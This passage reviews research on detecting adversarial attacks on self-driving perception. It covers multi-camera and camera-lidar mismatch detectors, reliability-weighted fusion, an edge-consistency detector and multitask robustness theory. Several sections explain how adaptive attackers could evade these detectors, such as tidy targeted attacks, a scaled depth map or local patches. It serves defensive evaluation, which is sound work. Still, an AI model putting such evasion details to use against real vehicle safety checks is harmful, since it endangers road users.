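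It is unclear how much comparing views contributes to AD²'s perfect score. The attacks altered all three camera views together, so there was no intact view from the same moment to compare them with. In some pairs, the previous frame was attacked too. AD² must have detected either traces of the attacks or inconsistencies among the altered images. CyberDet, an older detector that looks for traces in differences computed within an image, reached 98.1% accuracy on the same test, so the traces alone may be enough to detect the attacks.

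All three attacks appeared in both training and testing, so the result doesn't show how AD² would handle a fourth. AD² would have to label an unfamiliar attack as either "normal" or one of the three attacks it was trained on. A wrong attack label would still raise the alarm, but "normal" would not. Sahu and colleagues also tested detectors that look for unusual images without learning the attacks. The best of these had an AUROC of 1.0 for blur, 0.63 for interference and 0.5 (chance) for ghost objects.

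They also did not test attackers who know about the detector, arguing that such attacks would require very precise acoustic or electromagnetic patterns. This is plausible for Poltergeist and ESIA, but SNAL is a digital perturbation that an attacker already computes by optimisation. A white-box attacker could easily add a term to that optimisation that pushes AD² towards outputting "normal".

The architecture could be adapted to a camera and a lidar by giving the lidar its own feature network and using the transformers to compare the embeddings, but the detection rates do not apply to that pairing. The comparison would be harder to learn, because neighbouring cameras show similar colours and textures where their views overlap, while a lidar scan shows mainly shape and distance. However, blur or interference in the cameras would not affect the lidar, giving the detector the independent view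 it lacked in these tests.

### Learning from faults or from attacks

The Huawei monitor learned from artificially misaligned and mistimed pairs, and AD² from known attacks, so they probably miss different problems. The Huawei monitor learned how a correct pair fits together, and may miss a perturbation that leaves the outlines in place. Because AD² learned what particular attacks look like, it may miss an attack that looks different, and perhaps also an accidental fault such as a camera that has slipped out of position.

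Studies of single images show that detectors can recognise unfamiliar attacks if these resemble the ones in training. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) trained a detector on FGSM, a one-step relative of PGD, and reports 99.8% average accuracy on other gradient attacks. On TIPIM, a less similar attack, the macro-F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each class, was only 84%. Training on a different gradient attack raised the score to 98%. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found that a detector trained only on PGD worked well on four other attacks.

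Transfer can be much worse when the attacks have less in common. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested detectors of attacks on computer networks, leaving one type of attack out of training each time. A common decision-tree method caught only 10% of port scans and 4% of password-guessing attempts when those types were left out. Chance also affected the results, as one neural network caught 88% of an unfamiliar type in one training run and none in the other four. Network traffic is very different from camera images, but this variation is a good reason to repeat such tests with several training runs.

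Detecting an unfamiliar attack is also different from resisting an adaptive one. Yang and colleagues recomputed the attacks against the current system at every training step, which prepares it for adaptive attacks better than a fixed collection of attacks would. But they trained and tested on KITTI with the same kind of PGD and the same ε. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier, which also learned from attacks on the whole system, did much worse when the attacks used a different measure of distance.

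### Reliability weights inside fusion

Some fusion networks learn how far to trust each sensor without raising an alarm. Sadeghian, Hooshyaripour and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection*, use contrastive learning on matching and corrupted pairs of camera and lidar embeddings. The system then calculates a confidence between 0 and 1 for each sensor and multiplies that sensor's contribution by it. For the lidar, the confidence is

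C = σ(w · z + b),

where z is the lidar embedding, w and b are learned, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

This formula uses only the lidar's embedding. The camera influences the confidence score through training, but the system doesn't compare the two embeddings when it calculates the score on the road. An attacker who changes one sensor's data could therefore aim for a high score without having to match the other sensor's data.

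Sadeghian and colleagues tested their system on nuScenes with missing and incomplete data. With no lidar points, it reached 24.6 mAP, compared with 20.4 without the reliability module and 12.4 for a version of BEVFusion. When half the points inside objects were missing, the module raised mAP from 50.3 to 53.1. They did not test adversarial attacks.

In *SARFusion*, Zhao, Zheng and Li (2026) choose which sensors to use for each possible object. A learned router sends the object to a camera branch, a lidar branch or a branch that uses both, based on the data around the object and the overall conditions. In training, they degraded or removed one sensor's data and taught the router to pick the other. In fog, the system had an mAP of 69.2, nearly eight points above the best other method in their comparison. In clear conditions, it was only 0.4 points better than a single fusion branch.

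The router chooses separately for each object, so it avoids the Huawei monitor's problem of averaging over a whole scene. But a router that has learned to recognise fog or missing data may still rely on a sharp image that contains an adversarial perturbation. Zhao and colleagues tested bad weather, strong sunlight and the failure of one sensor, but not adversarial attacks. The router's final choice has no usable gradient, but the probabilities that determine it do, so a white-box attacker could build a substitute loss from them.

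Some evidence suggests that learned weights help against tampering with radar. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* tested five existing networks in October 2026, attacking one sensor at a time without using gradients. For one object detector, strong blur in the camera images cut the mAP by a quarter, while removing 70% of the radar points cut it by less than 3%. The study attributes the small effect partly to the networks filtering radar points and giving doubtful ones less weight. The networks also depend mainly on the camera, so damage to the radar would matter less even without this weighting.

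*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* also proposes a learned gate that would weigh both sensors by their estimated uncertainty and their agreement with each other. During training, the gate would learn which route through the network gives the smallest error, whatever the type of attack. For example, if the loss were 2 for the camera route, 0.5 for the radar route and 1 for the fused route, one version of the formula would set target weights of 0.12, 0.55 and 0.33. This might help the gate cope with unfamiliar attacks, and the paper recommends testing it on perturbations left out of training. The paper states that it did not evaluate any of these proposals.

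When two sensors disagree, the study suggests predicting the current scene from earlier fused scenes and the car's motion, then suspecting the sensor whose reading is further from the prediction. This could catch a sudden attack. But if an attack begins gradually and goes unnoticed, the earlier scenes will already contain its errors, and the prediction may be closer to the attacked sensor's reading.

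## Comparing edges in the image, the depth map and the segmentation

A car with only one camera can still compare the image with the depth map and segmentation computed from it. At the edge of a parked van, the distance jumps from the van to the street behind it, the class changes from "car" to "road" or "building", and the colour usually changes too, so the three should share many outlines. Klingner and colleagues built a mismatch detector that measures how well these outlines coincide. They report that it withstands white-box attackers, which few detectors have done.

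### One encoder and two decoders

The network passes a 640 by 192 pixel colour image through a single ResNet-18 encoder. Two decoders of the same design then turn the encoder's features into a depth map and a segmentation. Sharing the encoder saves computing time, but a perturbation that corrupts its features affects both outputs.

The segmentation decoder learned from labelled Cityscapes images, and the depth decoder learned from KITTI videos without distance labels. To train the depth decoder, the program uses the predicted depth to work out where each pixel of one frame should appear in a neighbouring frame, and counts differences in colour and structure as errors.

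### From edges to a vote

An edge in the image is the difference in colour between neighbouring pixels, averaged over the three colour channels. The detector calculates it separately for vertical and horizontal neighbours. An edge in the depth map is the difference in inverse depth (1 divided by the distance) between neighbouring pixels, after the detector has divided the inverse depth map by its mean. The edge value in the segmentation is 1 where two neighbouring pixels have different classes and 0 where they have the same class.

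The detector compares the edge maps by structural similarity (SSIM), a common measure of how alike two images are. For two small patches a and b with means ā and b̄, variances s²ₐ and s²ᵦ and covariance sₐᵦ, it is

SSIM = (2āb̄ + c₁)(2sₐᵦ + c₂) / ((ā² + b̄² + c₁)(s²ₐ + s²ᵦ + c₂)),

where c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for a whole image is the average over all patches. Identical patches score 1. Take a strip of four pixels with an edge at the third, (0, 0, 1, 0), and another with the edge at the second, (0, 1, 0, 0). Both have a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875, but their covariance is −0.0625. Without the constants, their similarity is −0.125/0.375, or −0.33. SSIM is therefore sensitive to the position of an edge as well as its strength.

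The detector compares three pairs, each with its own threshold set on clean images. It raises an alarm if at least two pairs fall below their thresholds. The clean averages below are the published ones for KITTI, and the other numbers are invented.

| Pair | Clean average | Threshold | Attacked image | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation and image | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.14 | Alarm |
| Image and depth | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.32 | No alarm |
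| Segmentation and depth | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.29 | Alarm |

Two of the three votes are for an alarm. Even the averages for clean inputs are far below 1, partly because shadows and textures cause edges in the image that don't appear in the depth map.

Klingner and colleagues allow a false alarm rate of 5%. They appear to have set the thresholds and measured the detection rates on the same validation sets, so the false alarm rate may not stay at 5% on unfamiliar roads.

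### Training the outputs to agree

A drop in agreement is easier to notice if clean images agree well to begin with. Klingner and colleagues therefore added an edge-consistency loss to the usual losses for segmentation and depth:

J = J_seg + J_depth + μ J_con

J_con is 1 minus the average SSIM over the three pairs and the two edge directions. Because training needs a gradient and the class map has none, J_con uses segmentation edges calculated from the class probabilities, which change smoothly.

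The weight μ is only 0.003. A larger weight on a single pair improved that pair at the expense of another. Training only the image and depth edges to agree raised their similarity from 0.34 to 0.52, but the similarity of segmentation and depth fell from 0.41 to 0.24. With all three pairs and the small weight, similarity rose only slightly, from 0.20 to 0.21 for image and segmentation, from 0.34 to 0.36 for image and depth, and from 0.41 to 0.44 for segmentation and depth. Segmentation accuracy rose by 1.5 points, and depth accuracy hardly changed.

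These small gains greatly increased the detection rate. For the one-step attack FGSM, it rose from 70% to 97% on KITTI at attack size 8, and from 82% to 100% on Cityscapes at attack size 4. The detector adds almost nothing to the running time, and the whole system processes 20 images a second on an older graphics card.

### Detection by perturbation size

The table gives detection rates at a 5% false alarm rate. Klingner and colleagues define perturbation size as the root mean square change over all pixel values, whereas ε elsewhere is the largest change allowed to any one value. The two are essentially the same for FGSM, which changes every value by the full ε. BIM applies FGSM repeatedly and is closely related to PGD. Salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels black or white.

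| Change to the image | KITTI, size 4 | KITTI, size 8 | KITTI, size 16 | Cityscapes, size 2 | Cityscapes, size 4 | Cityscapes, size 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 49% | 96% | 100% | 49% | 99% | 100% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 6% | 12% | 99% | 4% | 11% | 65% |
| FGSM | 42% | 97% | 100% | 43% | 100% | 100% |
| BIM | 28% | 74% | 98% | 38% | 86% | 99% |
| PGD | 31% | 71% | 96% | 37% | 85% | 100% |
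| O-PGD | 26% | 62% | 99% | 37% | 89% | 100% |

The detector's main weakness is PGD at size 4 on KITTI. Klingner and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks already fool the network badly, but the detector misses more than two in three of them. They suggest using more robust training against small perturbations and the detector against large ones, and conclude that a network would only need to be robust up to a size of about 4 to 8. That is reasonable for Cityscapes, but on KITTI the detector still misses 29% of PGD attacks and 38% of O-PGD attacks at size 8, so the network would have to be robust to somewhat larger perturbations.

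The paper does not explain why the detector does so much better on Cityscapes. One possible reason is that the segmentation branch was trained only on Cityscapes labels. Its outlines on KITTI may be less reliable even without an attack, which would require lower thresholds.

### Why ordinary noise raises the alarm

At size 4 on KITTI, the detector caught random Gaussian noise slightly more often than FGSM. It therefore responds to image corruption in general, and a high detection rate is not evidence that it can distinguish attacks from other corruption.

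The way the detector calculates edges may explain this. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 4 makes neighbouring pixels in a smooth area, such as the sky, differ by about 4.5 levels on average. This fills the image's edge map with faint false edges, even if the depth map and the segmentation don't change. Two of the three pairs include the image, and two votes are enough for an alarm, so in principle the detector can raise an alarm when the depth map and the segmentation are both correct.

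Klingner and colleagues tested the detector on networks that perform only one task, where it can only compare the output with the image. Averaged over six FGSM perturbation sizes on Cityscapes, the detection rate was 73% with depth alone and 67% with segmentation alone, compared with 75% for the full vote. These results also suggest that most of the detector's power against this attack comes from comparing outputs with the image, and that comparing the two tasks with each other adds little.

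Salt-and-pepper noise is an exception because it changes few pixels. If each affected pixel value changes by about 128 levels, a root mean square change of 8 means that only (8/128)² of the pixel values, or one in 256, are affected. The false edges are strong but sparse, so most patches have none and the average barely changes. On KITTI the detector caught only 12% of these images.

These alarms have some use, since detecting noise in the camera image may well help a car. But an attacker can choose a perturbation that varies slowly from pixel to pixel and so adds few edges to the image. None of the published attacks was designed to do this directly.

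### The white-box test

Klingner and colleagues did test an attacker who knows the network and the detector. The attack uses PGD to maximise

J_depth + J_seg − μ̃ J_con,

so it tries to make both outputs wrong while keeping the edges consistent. They tried two values of the weight μ̃, 0.01 and 1. The detection rates on KITTI hardly changed:

| Attack | Size 4 | Size 8 | Size 16 | Size 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
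| Segmentation only | 31% | 71% | 96% | 91% |
| Depth only | 16% | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Both tasks | 26% | 74% | 98% | 93% |
| Both tasks and detector, weight 0.01 | 28% | 76% | 99% | 93% |
| Both tasks and detector, weight 1 | 28% | 77% | 96% | 94% |

On Cityscapes, adding the detector to the attack also changed the rates by no more than three points. In their discussion of the results, Klingner and colleagues conclude that the detector "cannot be fooled even if the attacker has white box knowledge". They are more cautious in their closing summary, where they write that such an attacker cannot easily fool it.

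They suggest that making the outputs wrong conflicts strongly with keeping them consistent with the image. Each step of the attack also changes the outputs, so a step that makes the image more consistent with the current outputs may make it inconsistent with the next ones. They cite a theory that attacks become harder to optimise as the number of tasks grows.

The results fit this explanation, but an adaptive attack that does no better than one designed without considering the detector may simply be too weak. The optimiser may have failed to lower J_con, or it may have lowered J_con without stopping the alarms, which would mean that J_con was a poor substitute for the detector's real score. The detection rates alone cannot show which happened, and Klingner and colleagues do not report J_con under attack.

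### Two weights and a substitute loss

The weights may have been too small to have much effect. J_con normally lies between 0 and 1, while the segmentation loss has no upper limit. If the network gives a pixel's correct class a probability of 0.0001, that pixel contributes 9.2 to that loss before class weighting.

PGD in its usual form uses only the sign of the combined gradient. As an invented example, suppose that raising one pixel value by one level adds 0.05 to the two task losses together and 0.002 to J_con. The combined change is 0.04998 with a weight of 0.01 and 0.048 with a weight of 1. Both are positive, so the attack raises the pixel value by the same amount as it would without J_con. Only a weight above 25 would reverse the step. If J_con had this little influence in the actual attacks, that would explain why detection barely changed with either weight. A convincing test would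 increase the weight until the attack stopped fooling the network, and check whether any attacks before that point went undetected.

J_con can also mislead the attacker. The detector looks for a change of class between neighbouring pixels, while J_con adds up the changes in class probabilities and divides by the number of classes, here taken as 19. Consider two pairs of neighbouring pixels near a kerb:

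| | Road probability | Pavement probability | Edge in J_con | Edge in the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.51, then 0.49 | 0.49, then 0.51 | 0.04/19 = 0.002 | 1 |
| Pair B | 0.95, then 0.55 | 0.05, then 0.45 | 0.80/19 = 0.042 | 0 |

The edge in pair B is much stronger under J_con, but the detector marks an edge only in pair A. An attack could improve J_con by weakening an unwanted edge from 0.04 to 0.002, while the detector still marks that edge at full strength.

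Attackers could improve on the published attack by sharpening the probabilities before calculating the edges, so that J_con behaves more like the detector. They could also use the real class map to calculate the score and the smooth probabilities only to calculate its gradient. The comparison between image and depth needs no substitute for the class map, because neither set of edges depends on it. Two votes raise the alarm, so an attacker needs only two of the three pairs to pass, but the published attack tries to improve all three.

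### What O-PGD optimised

The good results against O-PGD look like stronger evidence, since Bryniarski and colleagues designed this attack for conflicting goals. If conflicting gradients were the only obstacle, O-PGD should have done much better than PGD. On KITTI, the detection rate was 5 points lower for O-PGD than for PGD at size 4 and 9 points lower at size 8. On Cityscapes, it was 4 points higher at size 4.

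But O-PGD needs the gradient of the detector's score, and this detector's score has no complete gradient. Klingner and colleagues write that O-PGD "implicitly optimizes at fooling our detection method", but they do not say which function supplied the gradient. It may have been J_con, which has the weaknesses described above. If the attack used no gradient from the detector, it would have been little more than PGD.

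O-PGD also needs a rule for deciding when it has fooled the network and can switch to attacking the detector. A segmentation of 640 by 192 pixels has 122,880 labels, and the paper does not say how many must be wrong before the attack switches. If all of them must be wrong, O-PGD would hardly ever attack the detector. Klingner and colleagues say their code is public, so others should be able to settle both questions. Until someone does, the O-PGD results are weak evidence that the detector can resist an adaptive attack.

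### Wrong outputs with the right edges

Being wrong and being consistent do not always conflict. The detector looks only at edges, so it cannot notice errors that leave them in place. If a segmentation labels every road as pavement and every pavement as road, each of those labels is wrong but every boundary stays where it was. The depth edges have a similar blind spot, because the detector divides inverse depth by its mean. Take three pixels at 10, 20 and 40 metres:

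| Distances | Inverse depth | After dividing by the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 40 m | 0.100, 0.050, 0.025 | 1.71, 0.86, 0.43 |
| 20, 40, 80 m | 0.050, 0.025, 0.0125 | 1.71, 0.86, 0.43 |

If an attack doubled every distance in the depth map, the depth edges would stay in the same places, but a car that trusted these distances would brake much too late.

An attacker could aim for wrong outputs with tidy outlines by using a targeted attack, which specifies the wrong answer in advance. All the published attacks on this detector were untargeted. They only maximised the error, regardless of whether the resulting output was tidy or chaotic.

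A targeted attack might still fail. Producing a particular wrong output can take a larger perturbation than producing any wrong output, and the perturbation also adds edges to the image. On KITTI, random noise of size 8 is enough to trigger the detector 96% of the time, so the attacker would also have to keep the perturbation smooth. The detector's sensitivity to noise may be its best protection against targeted attacks.

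Attackers can also limit the damage to one object. In *Consistent Semantic Attacks on Optical Flow*, Koren, Talker and colleagues (2022) attack networks that estimate how each pixel moves between frames. They point out that a quick look at the output reveals an ordinary attack. Their attack corrupts the motion of a chosen object or class, and an extra term in the loss keeps the rest of the output consistent.

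A similar attack on depth and segmentation would barely change a score averaged over the whole image. A car of 60 by 40 pixels covers about 2% of a 640 by 192 image. If the agreement between segmentation and depth fell from 0.44 to zero over the car and stayed the same elsewhere, the image's score would fall only to 0.431. Klingner and colleagues acknowledge that their detector may do worse against local perturbations.

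### A manhole cover that fools both tasks

No later study appears to have attacked this detector directly, but several have attacked the tasks it compares. *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* tested printed patches and billboards against segmentation alone. In *Adversarial Manhole*, Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues (2024) designed a patch that looks like a decorated manhole cover and attacks depth estimation and segmentation together. It makes the road appear blocked by something very close.

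The patch was optimised on images from the CARLA simulator, against one depth network and a separate segmentation network. The loss is lower when the depth network predicts a depth near zero on the patch and the segmentation network labels it as a class such as wall, person or vehicle instead of road. It is also lower when the patch has smooth colours and resembles real manhole covers. At each step, the program changed the patch's position, orientation and brightness so that the patch would work from more than one viewpoint.

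| Patch optimised against | Average depth error on the patch | Road pixels on the patch given another class |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (ordinary manhole cover) | 3% | 0% |
| Depth only | 43% | 0% |
| Segmentation only | 5% | 96% |
| Both | 43% | 96% |

The patches designed for one task had almost no effect on the other, so comparing the two outputs might have caught them. The joint patch was as effective on each task as the patch designed for that task alone, so the two goals did not noticeably conflict in this setting. The two networks were separate, whereas Klingner and colleagues' tasks share an encoder, which would probably make a joint attack easier.

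Suryanto and colleagues did not test their adversarial manhole cover against a mismatch detector. An ordinary cover has an outline in the image but none in the depth map or the segmentation. The adversarial cover adds an outline to each of those, so the three might agree better. They would not match exactly, because the segmentation error is about the size of the patch, while the depth error covers more than twice that area and extends to the bottom of the image.

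In simulation, the patch affected an approaching car's depth estimation only within 2.4 metres and its segmentation only within 2.2 metres. At 10 metres a second, the car covers 2.4 metres in about a quarter of a second. The patch could cause sudden braking, but only just before the car reached it.

### Camouflage and conflicting gradients

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*, measured how much conflicting gradients weaken an attack. They optimised a camouflage pattern that covers a car, using images from CARLA. One version attacked the object detector Swin-T and the segmentation network KNet together. They compared adding the two networks' gradients directly with first adjusting any that conflict, one small square of the pattern at a time. Lower scores mean a more successful attack.

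| Camouflage optimised against | Gradients | Object detection (average precision) | Segmentation (intersection over union) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (normal car) | – | 93.8 | 83.8 |
| Two object detectors | Adjusted | 41.5 | 71.4 |
| Object detector and segmentation | Added up | 57.1 | 59.4 |
| Object detector and segmentation | Adjusted | 46.6 | 37.9 |

Adjusting the gradients improved the attack on both tasks, so much of the apparent conflict between the tasks came from the optimiser. Some conflict remained, since the joint camouflage did slightly worse against object detection than the one designed only for that. The white-box attack on the edge detector also summed its losses, which may have weakened it in the same way. The camouflage also worked on some networks that Liu and colleagues had not used to design it. For example, it reduced MaskFormer's segmentation score from 85.1 to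 27.1.

They also attacked object detection together with depth estimation, using a loss that pushes the predicted distance to the car's surface towards infinity. They did not attack depth and segmentation as a pair. An attack that removed a car from both the depth map and the segmentation would leave the two in agreement, and only the car's outline in the image would contradict them.

Klingner and colleagues suggest running the detector on separate parts of the image to catch local attacks. This should help if a patch disturbs only one output, or leaves different outlines in each. But as with the Huawei monitor, running many local checks would require stricter thresholds to keep false alarms at 5% of images. The checks would also have to avoid flagging ordinary shadows and road markings, which have outlines in the image but not in the depth map. The same is true of a car that an attack has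 removed from both outputs.

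## Whether more tasks make a network harder to attack

Klingner and colleagues partly explained why white-box attacks on their edge detector failed with the theory that attacks become harder as the number of tasks grows. *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) gives the main argument for this theory. If attacking each task requires changing the input in a different direction, attacking all of them at once should be harder than attacking one. The mathematics is correct under its assumptions, but those assumptions are narrow, and later tests gave mixed results.

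### How gradients cancel

Mao and colleagues consider a network with one shared encoder and a decoder for each of M tasks. The attacker tries to raise the average of the M losses. They define vulnerability as the largest change in this average that a perturbation of a given length can cause. For a tiny perturbation the loss is almost a straight slope, so the largest change is the length of the perturbation times the length of the joint gradient,

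g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_M) / M,

where each gᵢ is the gradient of one task's loss. Suppose that the task gradients average to zero over many images, that all have the same variance σ², and that every pair has the same correlation ρ. Squaring the sum gives M terms of σ² and M(M − 1) terms of ρσ², so

E‖g‖² = σ² (1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M.

The joint gradient is therefore √((1 + (M − 1)ρ)/M) times as long as the gradient of a single task. The published theorem allows a different covariance for each pair of tasks, and reduces to this formula when the covariances are all equal.

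The formula can also be read as the length of the step an attacker needs. If two losses have unrelated gradients, (1, 0) and (0, 1), a step of length 1 along the first gradient raises the first loss by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. A step of length 1 along the diagonal raises both losses by 0.71, so raising both by 1 takes a step of length 1.41.

| Correlation of two tasks | Length of joint gradient, relative to one task | Step needed to raise both losses as much as one |
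|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 times as long |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.15 times as long |
| 1 | 1 | the same |

With ten unrelated tasks, the factor falls to 0.32. Mao and colleagues conclude that no perturbation could fool infinitely many unrelated tasks at once, but they note that most vision tasks are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the factor never falls below 0.71, however many tasks there are. Negative correlations would help the defender more. With a correlation of −0.5, two tasks have a factor of 0.5, so the attacker needs a step twice as long.

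### Small gains on street scenes, larger ones indoors

Mao and colleagues first treated each pixel of a segmentation as a separate task. As predicted, the joint gradient became smaller as they included more randomly chosen pixels. The decrease slowed as the chosen pixels became denser, which they attribute to correlation between neighbouring pixels.

They then trained networks on Cityscapes for segmentation, depth estimation and reconstruction of the input image. Under a PGD attack on all of a network's tasks together, the mean intersection over union for segmentation, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 15.8 with one task, 16.0 with two and 16.4 with three. The depth error fell from 6.8 to 6.1 and then 5.8.

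They also attacked one task at a time with an ε of 4. The theorem does not cover this case, because the attacker uses only one task's gradient. Any gain in robustness must come from how the second task changes the network during training.

| Cityscapes test | One task | With a second task |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation score, clean | 48.6 | 49.6 |
| Segmentation score, 100-step PGD | 10.2 | 11.2 |
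| Segmentation score, Houdini | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| Depth error, clean | 1.80 | 1.79 |
| Depth error, 100-step PGD | 10.8 | 9.7 |

The second task is reconstruction in the segmentation rows and segmentation in the depth rows. The Houdini attack directly targets the segmentation score. The second task helped in every row, but the attacks still ruined both outputs. Adversarial training helped much more, raising the segmentation score under Houdini from 5.0 to 17.1 with a single task. Adding depth estimation raised it further to 19.5.

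The gains were larger on Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scenes. Mao and colleagues trained 110 networks, each on a main task and one of ten partner tasks. Under PGD attacks, adding the partner task improved performance on the main task in 90 of the 110 cases, and the average improvement across all 110 was 10%. Segmentation improved most when paired with depth estimation, with its score rising from 13.4 to 19.3. One kind of depth estimation got 17% worse when paired with reshading, the task of predicting how a scene would look under a different light.

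The 90 cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because Mao and colleagues tried two weights for the partner's loss in each pair and kept the one that gave the more robust network. They don't mention using separate data to choose the weight. If partners made no difference, the better of two networks would still beat the single-task network by chance two times in three, or in about 73 of 110 cases.

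### The gain depends on how the attack measures size

Two years later, *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, by Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, repeated the comparison with 935 multi-task networks on Taskonomy. It measured how much an attack increases a task's error as a fraction of its clean error, so 0.86 means the error rose by 86%.

The earlier result held for attacks limited by L2 distance. Extra tasks no longer helped reliably when the limit applied to the change in each pixel instead, or when ε exceeded 4. With two larger encoders, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, 80% of the multi-task networks were more vulnerable to an attack on one task than their single-task counterparts.

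The two gradients from the earlier example suggest one reason why the measure of distance matters. If the attacker may change each pixel by up to 1, the best perturbation is (1, 1). It raises both losses by 1, as much as two separate attacks would. Although the gradients are unrelated, attacking the second task doesn't weaken the attack on the first, because the two gradients depend on different pixels. Real gradients overlap more, so some of the cancellation may remain.

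Ghamizi and colleagues tested 20 pairs of tasks with equal weights and an attack on the main task alone. Adding the partner task reduced vulnerability in 11 pairs and increased it in nine. Segmentation became more vulnerable with every partner, while the estimation of surface directions became less vulnerable with every partner. These results are more mixed than the paper's claim that single-task networks were never the more vulnerable ones under the per-pixel limit.

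### Why adding a vulnerable task can hurt

The theorem assumes that all tasks have gradients of similar size. If two unrelated gradients have lengths a and b, their average has length

√(a² + b²) / 2,

which is greater than a whenever b is more than √3, or about 1.73, times a. With a = 1 and b = 10, the joint gradient has a length of 5.0, so adding the second task makes the combined loss five times as vulnerable. Mao and colleagues had seen a case of this. The joint gradient became shorter with each task they added except depth estimation, which they put down to the large range of values that depth can take.

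Ghamizi and colleagues prove a bound for the general case. With equal weights, adding a task increases vulnerability by at most

ε · (length of the new task's gradient + length of the longest existing one),

using average lengths. The number of tasks does not appear. An upper limit cannot show that vulnerability actually rises, so they also tested it, by taking networks trained on five tasks and attacking more and more of the tasks together. Vulnerability often went up, mainly when segmentation joined the attack.

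This test is weak evidence of whether any one task became easier to fool, because the network stayed the same throughout. Adding a task with a large, sensitive loss raises the combined figure even if every other task is as robust as before. The 20 pairs are better evidence of real harm, because Ghamizi and colleagues trained a new network for each pair and measured the main task on its own.

### Task weights and stronger attacks

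Ghamizi and colleagues then replaced the equal weights with weights that other researchers had tuned for accuracy on clean images. This looked like an excellent defence against PGD. They also tested it against two stronger attacks. Auto-PGD adjusts its step size as it runs. WGD, which they designed, reweights the tasks at each step according to how much their losses have changed, so that it keeps attacking all of them. The table gives the relative increase in error.

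| Task measured and its partner | Weights | PGD | Auto-PGD | WGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, with depth | Equal | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| | Tuned | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Depth, with segmentation | Equal | 5.74 | 17.17 | 12.86 |
| | Tuned | 1.25 | 18.27 | 12.66 |

Tuning the weights appeared to cut the damage to depth estimation by more than three quarters, but the benefit disappeared under the stronger attacks. The tuned weights had made the gradients less useful to PGD without making the network more robust, the same fault that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had found in defences of image classifiers.

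A weak attack can reverse the conclusion about extra tasks. For the detection of edges where one object hides another, the error increase under PGD was 22.6 for the single-task network and between 12.9 and 19.3 with a second task, so every second task seemed to make the network harder to attack. The result reversed under the stronger Auto-PGD, where the increase was 81.8 for the single-task network and between 135 and 172 with a second task.

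Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that the choice of tasks matters more than their number. Extra tasks may help more alongside adversarial training than on their own. *GAT* (2023) combined the two and reached 56.2% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, outperforming eight other forms of adversarial training.

### Balancing the tasks during an attack

Conflict between tasks also depends on how the attacker combines their gradients. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks*, found that adding up the losses produced an attack much like one on segmentation alone, because the segmentation gradient dominated the sum. They instead divided each task's gradient by its current loss,

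g₁/L₁ + g₂/L₂ + … + g_M/L_M,

which favours the largest relative damage rather than the largest absolute one. On indoor scenes with an ε of 8, this raised the average relative loss of performance in a fully shared network from 59% to 89%. An attack on depth alone scored 106%, probably because depth errors have no upper limit and can dominate such an average.

Simply adding gradients also weakened the car camouflage that Liu and colleagues used to attack object detection and depth estimation together. That version cut average precision from 93.8 to 64.5 and caused a depth error of 20.4. When they adjusted conflicting gradients instead, precision fell to 46.1 and the depth error rose to 56.7. The adjustment worked best when applied separately to small squares of the pattern, because the two networks' gradients can conflict on a car's door and agree on its roof, which a single correlation for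 the whole image doesn't show.

When tasks share an encoder, an attack on one task tends to do more damage to the others. Zhang and colleagues measured this spread by dividing the damage to the other tasks by the damage to the attacked one. Moving from separate networks to a fully shared encoder raised this ratio from 0.02 to 0.46 for attacks on segmentation and from 0.08 to 0.15 for attacks on depth. They conclude that sharing makes networks less robust, but their results for total damage are mixed. Under the balanced attack, the fully shared network was damaged more than separate networks on one indoor dataset and less on the other.

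An attacker can also target the shared encoder instead of the tasks. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) used PGD to push an image's encoder features away from their original values, without using any task's loss. Their perturbations had a root mean square size of about 2.6. The table gives classification accuracy and mean intersection over union for segmentation.

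| Attack aimed at | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Classification | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| Segmentation | 40.6 | 9.2 |
| Encoder features | 0.1 | 11.6 |

One perturbation damaged performance on both tasks almost as much as the attacks designed for each task. Attacking a second task may well require the 41% larger perturbation that the theory predicts, but this offers little protection when the attacker can make a perturbation that large. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that a similar attack also significantly increased errors in depth estimation.

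### What the theory leaves open for a mismatch detector

Even if fooling several tasks were always harder, a mismatch detector might still fail, because an attacker might easily find wrong outputs that agree with each other. The theorem does not rule this out, since it only limits how much a small step can raise a combined loss.

The combined loss is a poor measure of what the attacker wants. Suppose a pedestrian covers 0.5% of an image and an attack removes them from the segmentation, raising the loss on those pixels from 0.1 to 9. The average loss over the image rises by less than 0.05. An attack that scrambles the whole segmentation might raise it by 2. The second attack is over 40 times as damaging by the theorem's measure, but it would also be easier for a mismatch detector to catch.

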